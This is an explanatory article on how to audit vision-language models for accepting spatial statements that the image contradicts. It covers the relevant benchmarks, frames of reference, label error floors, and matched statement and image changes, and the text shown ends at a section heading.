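# Auditing vision-language models for agreement with spatial statements the image contradicts

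## What it means to agree with a statement the image refutes

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together as input. People use VLMs to caption images, answer questions about them, and check whether descriptions match them. A model is useful for checking only if it can reject a false description. Short spatial statements are a convenient test of this because changing one word ("left" to "right", "above" to "below") can make a true statement false.

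A tester gives a model a photograph of a cup to the left of a plate, with the sentence "The cup is to the left of the plate", and tells it to answer TRUE or FALSE. The model answers TRUE. The tester then gives it the same photograph with "The cup is to the right of the plate", and it answers TRUE again. The second answer is wrong because the two sentences can't both be true from the camera's viewpoint. This example is invented, but *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) describes the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-chat, two openly available models that answer in words.

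The second TRUE is a case of wrong agreement, in which the model calls a contradicted statement true. A statement is contradicted only if the visible content of the image shows it to be false. If the plate hides part of the table, the image neither confirms nor refutes "There is a spoon behind the plate", so answering TRUE is overconfident but is not wrong agreement. Zhang and Lu (2026) make this distinction in *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using*, where the answer options are supported, contradictory and unknown. They do not treat a relation as false merely because the evidence lacks it.

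A statement that the image contradicts can also be ordinary. *ENTRAP-VL* (2026) gives the example of a doormat with "welcome" on it, where the sentence "the mat reads departure" is false, though it might be true of another doormat. Similarly, cups are often to the right of plates, so a model can't tell from general knowledge whether that is true in a given picture and has to use the image. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, made photographs for this purpose in which the objects stay the same and only the relation changes, such as a dog under a table and then the same dog on top of it. All 18 models they tried did poorly. A version of BLIP that came close to human accuracy on a standard set of picture questions reached 56%.

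### How a model gets from a picture and a sentence to an answer

A generative VLM, such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL, answers in words. *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design as a visual encoder, a language decoder, and an alignment module between them. The visual encoder turns the image into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), and the alignment module converts these into the form in which the decoder receives words. The decoder, a language model first trained on text, processes the image vectors and the prompt as one sequence and computes a probability for every possible next word. If "TRUE" is more probable than "FALSE", the answer is TRUE.

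This procedure has no separate step that compares the sentence with the picture, so the decoder has to learn to make that comparison during training. Other factors, such as a large share of agreeing replies in the training data, can also raise the probability of "TRUE".

A contrastive encoder such as CLIP outputs a similarity score instead of words. One network turns the image into a vector *v*, another turns the sentence into a vector *t*, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, *v·t* / (‖*v*‖‖*t*‖). Training raises this score for images and captions that belong together. A score of 0.27 for the cup sentence, for example, doesn't show whether the encoder accepts it, because there is no fixed score that a true sentence should reach. Thube therefore gives the encoder rival sentences and counts the higher-scoring one as its choice. Under this test the encoder can pick the wrong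 cup sentence but cannot accept both, whereas a model that judges each sentence separately can answer TRUE to both. So when CLIP seems to accept fewer false statements than LLaVA does, part of the difference may come from the test format.

### Errors that look the same

Much of the work on false output from VLMs concerns hallucination, as when a model asked to describe a picture mentions a fork that is not there. The model supplies that false claim itself, whereas in the cup case the tester supplies it and the model only has to reject it. Thube makes the same distinction. Other writers use "hallucination" more loosely. Wu and colleagues, for example, ask yes/no questions about relations and count a wrong yes as a "relationship hallucination".

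A model can also misread the picture. If the visual encoder reverses the cup's position, the model answers FALSE to "left" and TRUE to "right". Only the answer to "left" distinguishes this TRUE from the one in the opening example. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), a study of visual illusions, sorts pairs of answers to opposite questions into three groups: both right, opposite but wrong, and the same answer to both. Some models in that study gave opposite answers and were still wrong. A count of wrong TRUEs mixes such misreadings with cases where the model would have accepted either sentence.

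Sycophancy is siding with a view the user has expressed, against the evidence. In a common test, the model answers correctly, the user objects, and a sycophantic model retracts its answer. In the cup case, nobody objected, and the model had not given a correct answer it could retract.

The boundary is less clear when false text accompanies the image. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, paired pictures of odd scenes with a false sentence describing the ordinary version of the scene. Adding the sentence lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 7.9% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.6% to 52.3%. The prompt with the added sentence also told the models to prioritize the image, so the two conditions differ in more than the false text. Still, the opposite results are a reason not to assume that false text always misleads a model.

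### Four explanations for one wrong TRUE

A model may agree with a statement the image refutes because information about where the objects are doesn't reach the part of the model that produces the answer. It may recognise the cup and the plate but ignore the relation word. It may also tend to answer yes regardless of the statement, or agree because someone seems to be asserting it. These explanations predict different answers when the tester varies the statement and the wording. The neutral wording in the table is "Is the cup to the left or to the right of the plate?", which asserts nothing and can't sensibly be answered with yes.

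| Explanation | True statement ("left") | Inverted statement ("right") | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the relation | TRUE no more often than for the inverted statement | TRUE as often as for the true statement | Right about half the time |
| Ignores the relation word | TRUE, because both objects are there | TRUE, for the same reason | About half right, since the two options differ only in the word it ignores |
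| Habit of saying yes | TRUE | TRUE, most often where the evidence is weak | Mostly right |
| Defers to the speaker | TRUE | TRUE when someone asserts it, FALSE when it is only an item to check | Mostly right |

An inability to see the relation would not by itself produce the cup case very often. A model that has no information about position and tosses a fair coin for each answer says TRUE to both sentences on a quarter of the pairs (½ × ½) and FALSE to both on another quarter. To accept nearly every inverted statement, it also needs some lean towards yes. There is some evidence for the inability. Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) point out in *Who Is Left of Whom?* that the model must compute both where the objects are and which object the question is about and which is the reference point. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026) traces failures on single spatial judgments mainly to the stage that encodes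 object positions. Disabling parts of the network at those positions had the strongest effects for containment and nearness, so the finding is weaker evidence about left and right.

Other results suggest that VLMs often have the information but don't use it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared VLMs with a direct readout of their own visual encoders on tasks such as finding the matching point in a second picture, and the complete models did worse. *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that VLMs often attend to the right region of the image while giving a wrong answer. Neither work is about contradicted spatial statements. Song and colleagues come closer, using simple drawn scenes and a neutral left-or-right question. Five of their ten VLMs made no errors, even after the objects changed places or roles. This rules out an inability to see the relation for those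 five models on pictures that simple.

The best evidence that models ignore the relation word comes from CLIP's text encoder, which registers the word but loses most of that information when it condenses the caption into one vector. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) changed one relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and compared CLIP's vectors for the two versions. Their cosine similarity was 0.992, against 0.943 after a change of colour. They then trained a simple classifier to name the relation, out of 16, from the vector of an unedited caption, and tested it on edited ones. The paper subtracts the 1-in-16 chance rate from its scores. With that rate added back, the classifier named the new relation about 13% of the time from the vector for the whole caption and 99% of the time from the vectors at the relation word itself. Word counts alone gave about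 43%.

Their captions run to several sentences, which overstates the loss for a single sentence like the one about the cup. When only the edited sentence was left, CLIP kept about half of the information in the word counts, rather than a fifth. It is unclear how much of this applies to a generative VLM, whose decoder can attend to the relation word when it computes the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, the relation was easy to recover at the relation word and hard to recover at the end of the prompt. Colour was almost as hard to recover at the end, so the loss is not specific to relations.

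A statement about an absent object helps to separate ignoring the relation word from a habit of saying yes. A model that ignores only the relation word should reject "The cup is to the left of the teapot" when the picture has no teapot, while a model with a strong yes habit would accept it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tried something similar by replacing the object in question with a different one, so that a yes was always wrong. LLaVA-1.5-7B still said yes 63% of the time, and three newer Qwen3-VL models did so between 27% and 35% of the time. Ignoring relation words cannot explain those answers.

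Models do not always lean towards yes, however. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models on text alone, found that changing neutral A/B options to a yes/no question in English raised the number of answers equivalent to *no* by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), also about text, found some models strongly inclined to yes and others strongly inclined to no. The lean can also vary within one model. Wu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 said yes to 76% of plain questions about relations, and to 92% of questions about the same images that marked the two objects with coloured boxes. In both sets, half of the correct answers were no. The boxed questions were harder, and a plausible explanation is that the model defaults to yes when it gets little information from the image. If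 so, a lean towards yes and a failure to read the image can both contribute to the same wrong TRUE.

Deference, unlike a habit of saying yes, should depend on who is speaking. *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied the speaker for decision models, which pick from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text, on tasks such as sorting documents and spotting factory defects. The study added a wrong conclusion to each task and attributed it to a source. Among answers that had been correct without it, the wrong conclusion turned 13.35% into errors when it came from a previous system, 17.16% when it came from a user, 20.89% when the user was emphatic, and 29.14% when it came from a software tool. Neither poor vision nor a fixed lean towards yes predicts that ordering. A wish to please the user also seems unlikely to explain it, since the tool had more influence. These results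 do not settle whether a bare sentence with TRUE or FALSE after it counts as somebody's assertion.

### Why accuracy hides the failure

Suppose a test has 100 photographs, each with one true statement and one inverted statement that the photograph contradicts. A model that always answers TRUE has 50% accuracy, as does one that always answers FALSE, and a model that guesses at random has about 50%. They accept 100%, 0% and about 50% of the inverted statements, respectively. Higher accuracy doesn't show how often a model accepts inverted statements either. A model with 75% accuracy may accept every true statement and half of the inverted ones, or reject every inverted statement and half of the true ones.

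Real models come close to the extreme case. Wu and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5 had an accuracy of 53.15% on the boxed questions, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but answered yes to 95.53% of the questions whose right answer was yes. Since it answered yes to 92.37% of all the questions and the set was balanced, it must have answered yes to about 89% of those whose right answer was no (2 × 92.37 − 95.53). Neutral wording does not remove the problem, because a model can also favour "left" over "right" or the reverse. Song and colleagues gave text descriptions of scenes to Vicuna, the language model inside some versions of LLaVA, and it scored 50% by nearly always answering "left" or "above". When they required correct answers both before and after the objects changed places, it scored zero.

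Scoring statements in pairs is a stricter test, and recent models struggle with it. Zhang and Lu found that, on claims that rest on a single spatial fact, GPT-5.4 judged both the true and the false statement correctly in 37.92% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 36.83%. These figures don't measure how often the models agreed with false statements, because the models could also answer "unknown", and a pair also fails when the model does not accept the true statement.

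To measure wrong agreement itself, Thube paired two scores in a 2025 preprint and called the pair MATS (Multimodal Audit for Truthful Spatialization). The incorrect agreement rate (IAR) is the share of contradicted statements that the model calls true. The Spatial Consistency Score (SCS) is the share of statement pairs on which the model's verdict changes when the relation word is inverted. On the 200 statements above, the model that always answers TRUE has an IAR of 100% and an SCS of 0%, while the model that answers by coin toss gets about 50% on both.

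## Writing spatial statements that are certainly false of the image

An incorrect agreement rate is meaningful only if the image contradicts every statement used to calculate it. People who have built and rechecked spatial tests keep finding items where swapping a word, such as "left" for "right", didn't make the statement false.

### Where the statements come from

In *Visual Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Emerson and Collier (2022) built the VSR dataset by having people write statements for existing images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labels for the objects in them. A program picked two kinds of object, such as a cat and a laptop, and drew two photographs that each contained exactly one cat and one laptop, neither of them tiny. An annotator saw both photographs with the sentence "The cat is ___ the laptop" and chose, from a list of 71 relations, one that made the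 sentence true of one photograph and false of the other. Each sentence therefore gave one true item and one false item. The contrast kept annotators from choosing relations like "near", which fit almost any picture. It also means that every false statement in VSR is true of another real photograph of the same kinds of object.

This produced 12,809 items. At least three more people then labelled each item true or false without seeing the original label. Liu and colleagues kept an item only if at least two thirds of these people agreed with the original label, which left 10,972 items covering 66 relations. Of 100 disputed items the team examined, about 30 were plain mistakes and the rest were open to more than one reading. People disagreed most about closeness and about relations that depend on which way an object faces, such as "in front of", and least about relations such as "inside" and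 "part of".

Two new annotators then labelled 500 of the surviving items and matched the dataset's labels 95.4% of the time on average. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters from 0 (chance) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.895. This is very good agreement, but the annotators still disagreed with the labels on about one item in twenty-two, even after the doubtful items were removed.

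The alternative is to stage the photographs. For What's Up, Kamath and colleagues put a camera on a tripod and moved one object between shots, which gave 205 sets of four pictures. In about half of the sets, an object is on, under, left of or right of a table or chair. In the others, an object is in front of, behind, left of or right of another object on a black tabletop. The pictures leave little ambiguity because the background is plain and only two objects matter. Volunteers checked 100 items and found the correct caption obvious in all of them.

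That 100% isn't directly comparable with VSR's 95.4%, because the volunteers judged whether the correct caption was the obvious choice among several, while VSR's annotators labeled a single statement without knowing the answer. Finding no problems in 100 items is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Rendered scenes give even more control, because the program that draws the picture also has the position of every object. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, moved a ball around another object in steps of 10 degrees, making 36 images per scene. Goyal, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Rel3D*, built pairs of almost identical 3D scenes where a relation holds in only one of the two. But rendered scenes are less varied. Liu and colleagues point out that synthetic datasets often use spheres, which have no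 front or back, so these datasets avoid the problem of orientation, which is common with real objects.

### When the opposite relation is false

To write a spatial statement that is certainly false, a tester has to start from a true statement and invert it. "Left of" and "right of" are contraries, which means that from a single viewpoint they can't both be true but can both be false, for example when one cup stands directly behind another. "Left of" and "not left of" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. If the cup is to the left of the plate, "right of" must be false, but if "left of" is false, "right of" may be false too.

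Adding "not" always reverses a statement's truth value, but a model may then fail because it handles negation badly. Negations are also easy to confuse with other opposites. CLIP needs rival captions to choose between, so to test it Liu and colleagues paired "facing" with "facing away from" and "ahead of" with "not ahead of". One caption in the second pair is always true, but both captions in the first can be false, because a person standing side-on to a bus is neither facing it nor facing away from it.

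The ball scenes that Lee and colleagues rendered show how often such gaps and overlaps occur. They count a relation as true when the ball is less than 90 degrees from the relation's exact direction. Under this rule, the ball is to the left at 17 of the 36 positions, to the right at another 17, and neither at the positions directly in front and directly behind. A model that always answers yes therefore scores 17/36, or 47.2%, on their test instead of 50%. At 45 degrees, the ball is both "to the left of" and "in front of" the other object, so neither phrase can serve as the false version of the other. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem with COCO photographs, where an object can be both above another and to its left, so they only paired left with right and above with below.

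Lee and colleagues note that the region in which people accept "in front of" varies with the person and the situation, so people don't apply a 90-degree rule either. The program counts a ball at 80 degrees from exact left as "left", but a human reader could just as easily say it isn't, which makes it a poor test item.

"On" and "above" are often both true, as with a lamp on a table, so replacing one with the other may not make a statement false. Height in the image can also differ from height in the room because, as *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) explains, objects farther away on a shared surface appear higher in the image. For example, a plate behind a cup on the same table appears higher in the photograph, but it is not above the cup.

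This matters for anyone who generates statements automatically from bounding boxes, the rectangles that mark where each object is in a picture. In *Grounding Spatial Relations in Text-Only Language Models*, Azkune, Salaberria and Agirre (2024) wrote rules that derive relations such as "left of", "above" and "inside" from two boxes. They left out "close to" because two boxes can be adjacent while one object is far behind the other. The same lack of depth makes their "above" risky for auditing a VLM, as the plate shows. They also took their boxes from an automatic detector and accepted its mistakes. This was harmless because they were training a language model that never saw the pictures, but in an image test each mistake could become a wrong label.

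The table sorts common substitutions by whether the new statement is false, given that the original is true.

| True relation → replacement | Verdict | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| inside → outside | Safe | Only partial containment, such as a spoon sticking out of a cup |
| on top of → under | Safe for two separate objects in contact | Stacks and folded cloth, where both can hold |
| left of → right of | Conditional | The viewpoint must be clear and the objects must not be nearly level or overlap sideways |
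| above → below | Conditional | The height difference must exist in the scene and not only in the picture |
| in front of → behind | Conditional | The viewpoint must be clear and the difference in depth visible |
| facing → facing away from | Conditional | The object needs a recognisable front |
| near → far from | Unsafe | People draw the line in different places |
| on → above | Unsafe | Both are often true |
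| left of → in front of | Unsafe | Both can be true |

Models may also apply "in front of" and "behind" the wrong way round. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026), three models scored below chance on depth questions when they had the real image. The paper attributes this to the models picking up the depth cue but reversing it. Their wrong TRUE answers would then be misreadings, so left and right are a better first choice for an audit of wrong agreement.

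### Left of the car, but from where?

A photograph shows a car facing the camera, with a ball beside it in the left half of the picture. "The ball is to the left of the car" is true from the camera's viewpoint. A driver facing forward in the car has the ball on their right, so from the driver's viewpoint that statement is false and "The ball is to the right of the car" is true.

The frame of reference of a word like "left" is the viewpoint from which it applies. Linguists call the frame *relative* when it depends on a viewer, such as the camera, and *intrinsic* when it depends on the object's own front, as when a car's left is the driver's left. English allows both. Cars, chairs, sofas, dogs and people have fronts, but a ball or a plain vase doesn't, so it has no intrinsic left.

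How much trouble this causes depends on which way the car points. In each row below, the ball is on the picture's left.

| The car | "Left of the car", from the driver's seat | "Right of the car", from the camera | "Right of the car", from the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| faces away from the camera | True | False | False |
| faces the camera | False | False | True |
| is side-on, front towards the ball | False (the ball is ahead) | False | False |
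| is side-on, rear towards the ball | False (the ball is behind) | False | False |

The inverted statement is false from both viewpoints unless the car faces the camera. A tester who needs the statement to be certainly false can leave out photographs in which the car faces the camera.

To handle this ambiguity, VSR's annotators were to label a statement false only if it was false in both frames, and true otherwise. This makes VSR's false statements well suited to measuring wrong agreement. But replacing the relation in a true statement with its opposite doesn't always make it false. When the car faces the camera, both "left" and "right" count as true in VSR, so a model that answers TRUE to both is correct by VSR's labels. A test that assumes the camera's viewpoint would count the same pair of answers as wrong agreement.

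Liu and colleagues found that of 616 true statements about left and right, 518 (84%) were true only in the relative frame, 68 (11%) only in the intrinsic frame, and 30 (5%) in both. The opposites of the 68 intrinsic-only statements will usually be true from the camera's viewpoint, so someone who inverted all 616 and labelled the results false would mislabel about one in nine by that standard. The intrinsic reading was more common when the statement mentioned a person (16% against 9%), so pictures of people need extra care.

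VLMs mostly take the camera's viewpoint. Lee and colleagues asked nine of them about scenes like the one with the car without saying whose viewpoint to use. Six, including GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5, clearly preferred the camera's, and the other three, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear preference. When the prompt told the models to use the viewpoint of the object or of a person in the scene, all nine scored close to chance. More recently, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AlloEgo-VLM*, describe general VLMs as defaulting to the observer's viewpoint when a sofa faces the camera, and *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5-13B failed when another viewpoint in the scene differed from the camera's. So it is unlikely that many wrong TRUE answers to "right of" come from models using the driver's viewpoint.

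Writing the viewpoint into the statement, the obvious remedy, can make models less accurate. When Lee and colleagues added "From the camera's viewpoint" to their questions, accuracy by the camera's standard fell from 66.6% to 51.6% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 57.8% to 47.2% for GLaMM, another open model. A model that always says yes would also score exactly 47.2%. GLaMM's score hardly changed on a measure that rescales each model's probabilities to remove its general lean towards yes. The longer wording therefore seems to have made GLaMM more likely to say yes without affecting its ability to distinguish positions. This side effect is a problem for an audit of wrong agreement, and a good reason to choose pictures in which the frames agree rather than add words to the prompt.

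Translation can also change whether a statement is true. In English, the front of a ball is the side nearest the viewer. Lee and colleagues explain that Hausa speakers tend to project their own front onto the object, so "in front of the ball" means on the far side of it. GPT-4o followed the English convention even in Hausa, and a Hausa test that reused the English labels would mark that answer as correct.

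### How label errors set a floor

Exact knowledge of a scene doesn't guarantee good test items. In *VLM-UQBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a program to write questions about scenes from CLEVR, a set of rendered pictures of simple shapes that come with a complete list of the objects and their spatial relations. Although the program had a filter for ambiguous questions, the team later checked the 150 relation questions against the lists and kept only 56, because 70 had a description that fitted more than one object and another 24 had more than one correct answer.

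Some of their questions asked which object lies in a given direction, and these can easily have several right answers. TRUE/FALSE statements largely avoid this, but they don't avoid the larger problem of the 70. If a scene contains two metal cubes, one on each side of a sphere, then "The metal cube is to the left of the sphere" is true of one cube and false of the other, so neither TRUE nor FALSE is clearly wrong.

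Suppose that a share *e* of the statements labelled false are actually true. Let *f* be the rate at which a model accepts statements that really are false, and *h* the rate at which it accepts the mislabelled true ones. The incorrect agreement rate that the tester observes is

observed IAR = (1 − *e*) · *f* + *e* · *h*

A perfect model has *f* = 0 and *h* = 1, so its observed rate is *e*. With 5% bad labels, it appears to agree wrongly 5% of the time. When observed rates are this low, they can even rank a worse model above a better one. A model with *f* = 1% and *h* = 99% gets an observed rate of 5.9%, while a model that accepts twice as many truly false statements (*f* = 2%) and recognises only 60% of true ones gets 4.9%. Label quality matters most for good models, which are the ones people most want to compare. If *f* is 60%, 5% bad labels change the observed rate very little.

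Neuhaus and Hein (2025) show in *RePOPE* that this happens in practice. They relabelled POPE, a popular test that asks whether an object is in a COCO photograph. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous, compared with 9.3% and 13.8% of the "yes" labels. After they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous questions, the number of wrong "yes" answers almost doubled for most models on the subset where absent objects were chosen at random. InternVL2.5-26B, for example, went from 60 out of 1,500 (4.0%) to 111 out of 1,615 (6.9%).

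The rate went up because many photographs labelled as containing an object didn't contain it, and the models' mistaken yeses had counted as correct. On the part of POPE that asks about objects that often occur together, wrong yeses fell slightly, because more of the objects labelled absent were actually present. Label errors can therefore make wrong agreement look rarer than it is when they are among the true statements, and more common when they are among the false ones. On the benchmark's main score, InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth of 17. POPE tests whether objects are present, not where they are, but VSR also uses COCO's object labels, to find photographs with exactly one cat and one laptop. A second cat that COCO's labellers missed would cause the same problem as the second metal cube.

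A label that is correct for the whole scene can also be wrong for the input the model receives. *ReVSI* (2026) examined VSI-Bench, a video test with labels from 3D scans of rooms. Besides errors in the scans, it found that many questions became unanswerable or had a different right answer when the model received only some of the frames, as often happens. Cropping or shrinking a photograph before the model receives it can cause the same problem by removing the object that made the statement false.

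### Absurd and plausible falsehoods

"The table is inside the cup" is false of practically any photograph, so a model can reject it without looking at the image, but it has to look to reject "The cup is to the right of the plate". Both statements count equally towards an incorrect agreement rate, although only the second tests whether the model checks the statement against the image.

A model that accepts absurd statements is probably inclined to accept anything, or is failing to process the sentence at all. Failing to see where an object is would not explain the error, because general knowledge is enough to reject the statement. For the same reason, a low acceptance rate on absurd statements is little evidence that a model uses the image. Thube's MATS audit includes a set of absurd statements, so its results depend partly on whether a model has trouble disagreeing, processing the sentence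 or using the image.

Some false statements in What's Up are more plausible than the truth. Kamath and colleagues point out that a mug is normally on a table, not under it. When the photograph shows the mug under the table, "The mug is on the table" is false but fits what a model has learned about mugs. "The mug is under the table" is also false of the photograph with the mug on the table, but a model could reject it without using the image. The pictures on the black tabletop have no obvious default arrangement, so expectation gives a model little help with them. If a model rejects false statements about the tabletop pictures but accepts "on the table" for the mug underneath, it can evidently use the image, but expectation overrides what the image shows. Pooling results from the two sets of pictures would hide this difference.

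Models' reliance on prior expectation instead of the image is mostly a problem for vertical relations. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the blank-image tests in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, which covered 14 VLMs. Every capable model used the image for left and right, but answers about up and down relied largely on prior expectation. Any tester can easily run the same check. If a model rejects "The mug is under the table" as often when the picture is plain grey as when it shows the mug, the picture isn't causing its FALSE answers.

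### A procedure for checking items

These steps assume that the tester starts from photographs and wants statements that are false from every reasonable point of view.

1. Choose photographs with exactly one of each named object, and look for extra ones by eye instead of trusting existing labels. Leave out very small objects. Kamath and colleagues required each object to fill at least 3% of a COCO photograph, and Liu and colleagues at least 30,000 pixels.
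2. Write the true statement first. Discard the photograph if the objects are nearly level on the axis in question, or if they overlap along it.
3. Invert the relation with a pair from the safe or conditional rows of the first table, and check the condition. For left, right, front and behind, work out the answer from the camera and from the reference object's own front, and keep the item only if the new statement is false from both.
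4. Mark each false statement as absurd, neutral or more plausible than the truth, so that the rates can be reported separately.
5. Give the exact image that the model will receive to at least three people who don't know the intended answer. Let them choose between true, false and "can't tell". VSR offered only true and false, which forces people to guess about undecided cases.
6. Keep a false statement only if all of them call it false. VSR's two-thirds rule kept 85.6% of its items. All the validators agreed with the original label on 69.1%, so unanimity would have left about 8,850 items, which is still plenty for an audit.
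7. Have new people label a random sample of the items that remain, and publish the share of "false" statements that they call true or undecided as an estimate of the floor. If they find no problem in 300 false statements, the error rate is probably below 1%. Differences between models that are smaller than this estimate shouldn't be used to rank them.

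## Matched changes to the statement and the image

Suppose a photograph shows a cup to the left of a plate, and a model answers TRUE to "The cup is to the right of the plate." That answer alone doesn't show why the model agreed. To find out, the tester has to change one thing about the statement or the image and compare the new answer with what each explanation predicts.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency*, define such a matched change by three parts: a change *T* to the input, the change *A* that it makes to the right answer, and the set *S* of items for which the rule holds. If *a*(*x*) is the right answer to item *x*, then

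*a*(*T*(*x*)) = *A*(*a*(*x*)) for every *x* in *S*.

These pairs are used for training, but the definition works equally well for testing. The set *S* is easy to get wrong. Mirroring a photograph makes the false statement "the cup is right of the plate" true if the cup was on the left. If the cup was directly behind the plate, the statement is false both before and after. The training pairs exclude questions about written text when the picture is flipped, because flipping changes the writing too.

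### Changing the statement

Predicate inversion keeps the picture and the order of the objects, and replaces the relation word with its opposite. "The cup is to the left of the plate" becomes "The cup is to the right of the plate", and the verdict should change from TRUE to FALSE. If it stays TRUE, the relation word didn't affect the verdict. A change of verdict doesn't prove that the model used the picture, because a model that is biased towards the word "left" would accept the first sentence and reject the second whatever the picture showed.

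Role reversal keeps the picture and the relation word but swaps the objects, giving "The plate is to the left of the cup". The verdict should again change from TRUE to FALSE. Both sentences contain the same words, so a preference for "left" can't produce the change. As Song and colleagues point out, the image vectors are also identical if the model processes the image before the question. The model can only get both verdicts right if it tracks which object the sentence is about.

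Making both changes gives "The plate is to the right of the cup", which means the same as the original sentence, so the verdict should stay TRUE.

### Changing the picture

A location swap keeps the statement and exchanges the positions of the two objects in the image, so that the cup stands where the plate stood. Anything a model could guess from the statement alone stays the same, so if the verdict goes from TRUE to FALSE, the image caused the change. But the tester needs a second image, which usually means staging photographs or rendering scenes.

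Horizontal mirroring needs only the original photograph. It reverses left and right but doesn't change what is above or in front of what. The table starts from statements that are true of the original photograph from the camera's viewpoint.

| Statement, true of the original | Inverted statement, original picture | Original statement, mirrored picture | Inverted statement, mirrored picture |
|---|---|---|---|
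| The cup is to the left of the plate | False | False | True |
| The lamp is above the table | False | True | False |
| The ball is in front of the box | False | True | False |

Mirroring the image preserves "above" and "in front of", so it tests whether the model's verdict is stable. If the verdict changes, the model is reacting to something other than the relation. Because mirroring preserves depth order, it can't provide a contrasting picture for front and back, as *Decodable Is Not Grounded* notes, but a location swap can.

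Turning a photograph upside down makes the right answer about "above" unclear. If the photograph shows a lamp over a table, the lamp is now lower in the picture but still above the table in the room. When Cui and colleagues flipped What's Up photographs vertically, 28% to 50% of the answers about "on" and "under" didn't change, depending on the model, compared with only 0% to 4% of the left-right answers after a horizontal flip. Some models may have been describing the room rather than the picture, or recognising that one object supports the other. A second photograph is therefore a safer test of vertical relations than an upside-down one.

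Mirroring an image horizontally also reverses writing and turns left hands into right hands. Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right Claim Verification*, warn that such cues can invalidate the comparison, so a mug with a printed slogan is a poor choice of object for this test.

### Changing both together

If the tester mirrors the photograph and inverts the statement, the new statement, "The cup is to the right of the plate", is true of the mirrored image. A model that always answers TRUE passes this test, so passing it proves little. The test is useful for catching the opposite fault, which is answering FALSE whenever a statement contains "right" or a picture looks odd. A model with this fault can pass the separate inversion and mirror tests, but it fails this one.

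For left and right, Xiong and colleagues combine all the possibilities. The four sentences (cup or plate first, "left" or "right") and the two pictures give eight combinations, of which four are true if the original claim is true and the other four are false. Their score is the average log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model finds the words of a sentence, over the first four minus the average over the other four:

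*s* = ¼ Σ (true if the claim is true) − ¼ Σ (false if the claim is true)

If a model adds *b* to the log-likelihood of a particular sentence whatever the picture shows, *b* cancels out, because the sentence is true of one picture and false of the other, so *b* is added once and subtracted once. If a picture raises the log-likelihood of all four sentences equally, that increase also cancels out. Only the model's response to the match between sentence and picture remains.

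That response was often too weak to rely on. Xiong and colleagues let a system assert a claim only if its score passed a threshold. They chose the threshold on separate items to keep errors under 10% with a margin. On left-right statements from VSR, half of them true, the four models asserted between 5.9% and 14.3% of the claims. Vertical flips for "above" and "below" brought no stable improvement. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which services that return only text don't provide.

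Rewriting the text with a language model can introduce mistakes. Wang and Ling (2025), in *SVQA-R1*, asked GPT-4o to adapt questions and answers to mirrored pictures. It tended to swap "left" and "right" mechanically, and many results were inconsistent or contradictory. Most were correct once they told it to check that the answer had changed sides. An audit with one fixed sentence form can avoid this problem by using a simple program to replace the relation word.

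### Controls

A tester can leave out the image to find out how much of an answer comes from the text alone. But this also changes the form of the input, and a model may just reply that it has received no picture. A plain grey image of the same size is a cleaner control because only the pixels change. A mismatched image, meaning an ordinary photograph from another item, is cleaner still because the model can't react to the strangeness of a grey rectangle.

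*Decodable Is Not Grounded* used both on questions about where one object was relative to another, with two opposite directions as the choices. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on the two possible right answers, so guessing gives 50%.

| Relation | Real image | Grey image | Mismatched image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 82.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
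| Above/below | 69.8% | 70.3% | 68.6% |
| Front/back | 31.6% | 46.3% | 45.7% |

Without the right image, accuracy fell to chance for left and right and stayed about the same for above and below. It rose towards chance for front and back, as expected of a model that reverses the depth cue. The model got about 99% of the "above" cases right but only about 40% of the "below" cases, so it defaulted to "above". Black images, random noise and scrambled photographs produced much the same pattern.

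These results don't carry over to every set of pictures, so testers need to run the controls on their own items. On What's Up photographs, the same model scored 99.5% for both on/under and front/behind. With mismatched images, it scored 47.6% for on/under and 48.5% for front/behind.

The controls also need to be interpreted differently for TRUE/FALSE statements. If the control is a grey picture or a mismatched photograph without a cup, FALSE is a sensible answer to any statement about a cup, so a change from TRUE to FALSE shows only that the model noticed the objects were missing. An answer that stays TRUE is more informative, because it shows that the model isn't even checking for the objects.

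The remaining control is a true statement of the same form. Without it, a model that rejects every sentence containing "right of" looks perfect on the false statements. The mirrored photograph provides this control without extra work, because it makes the same sentence true.

### Where the models get left and right

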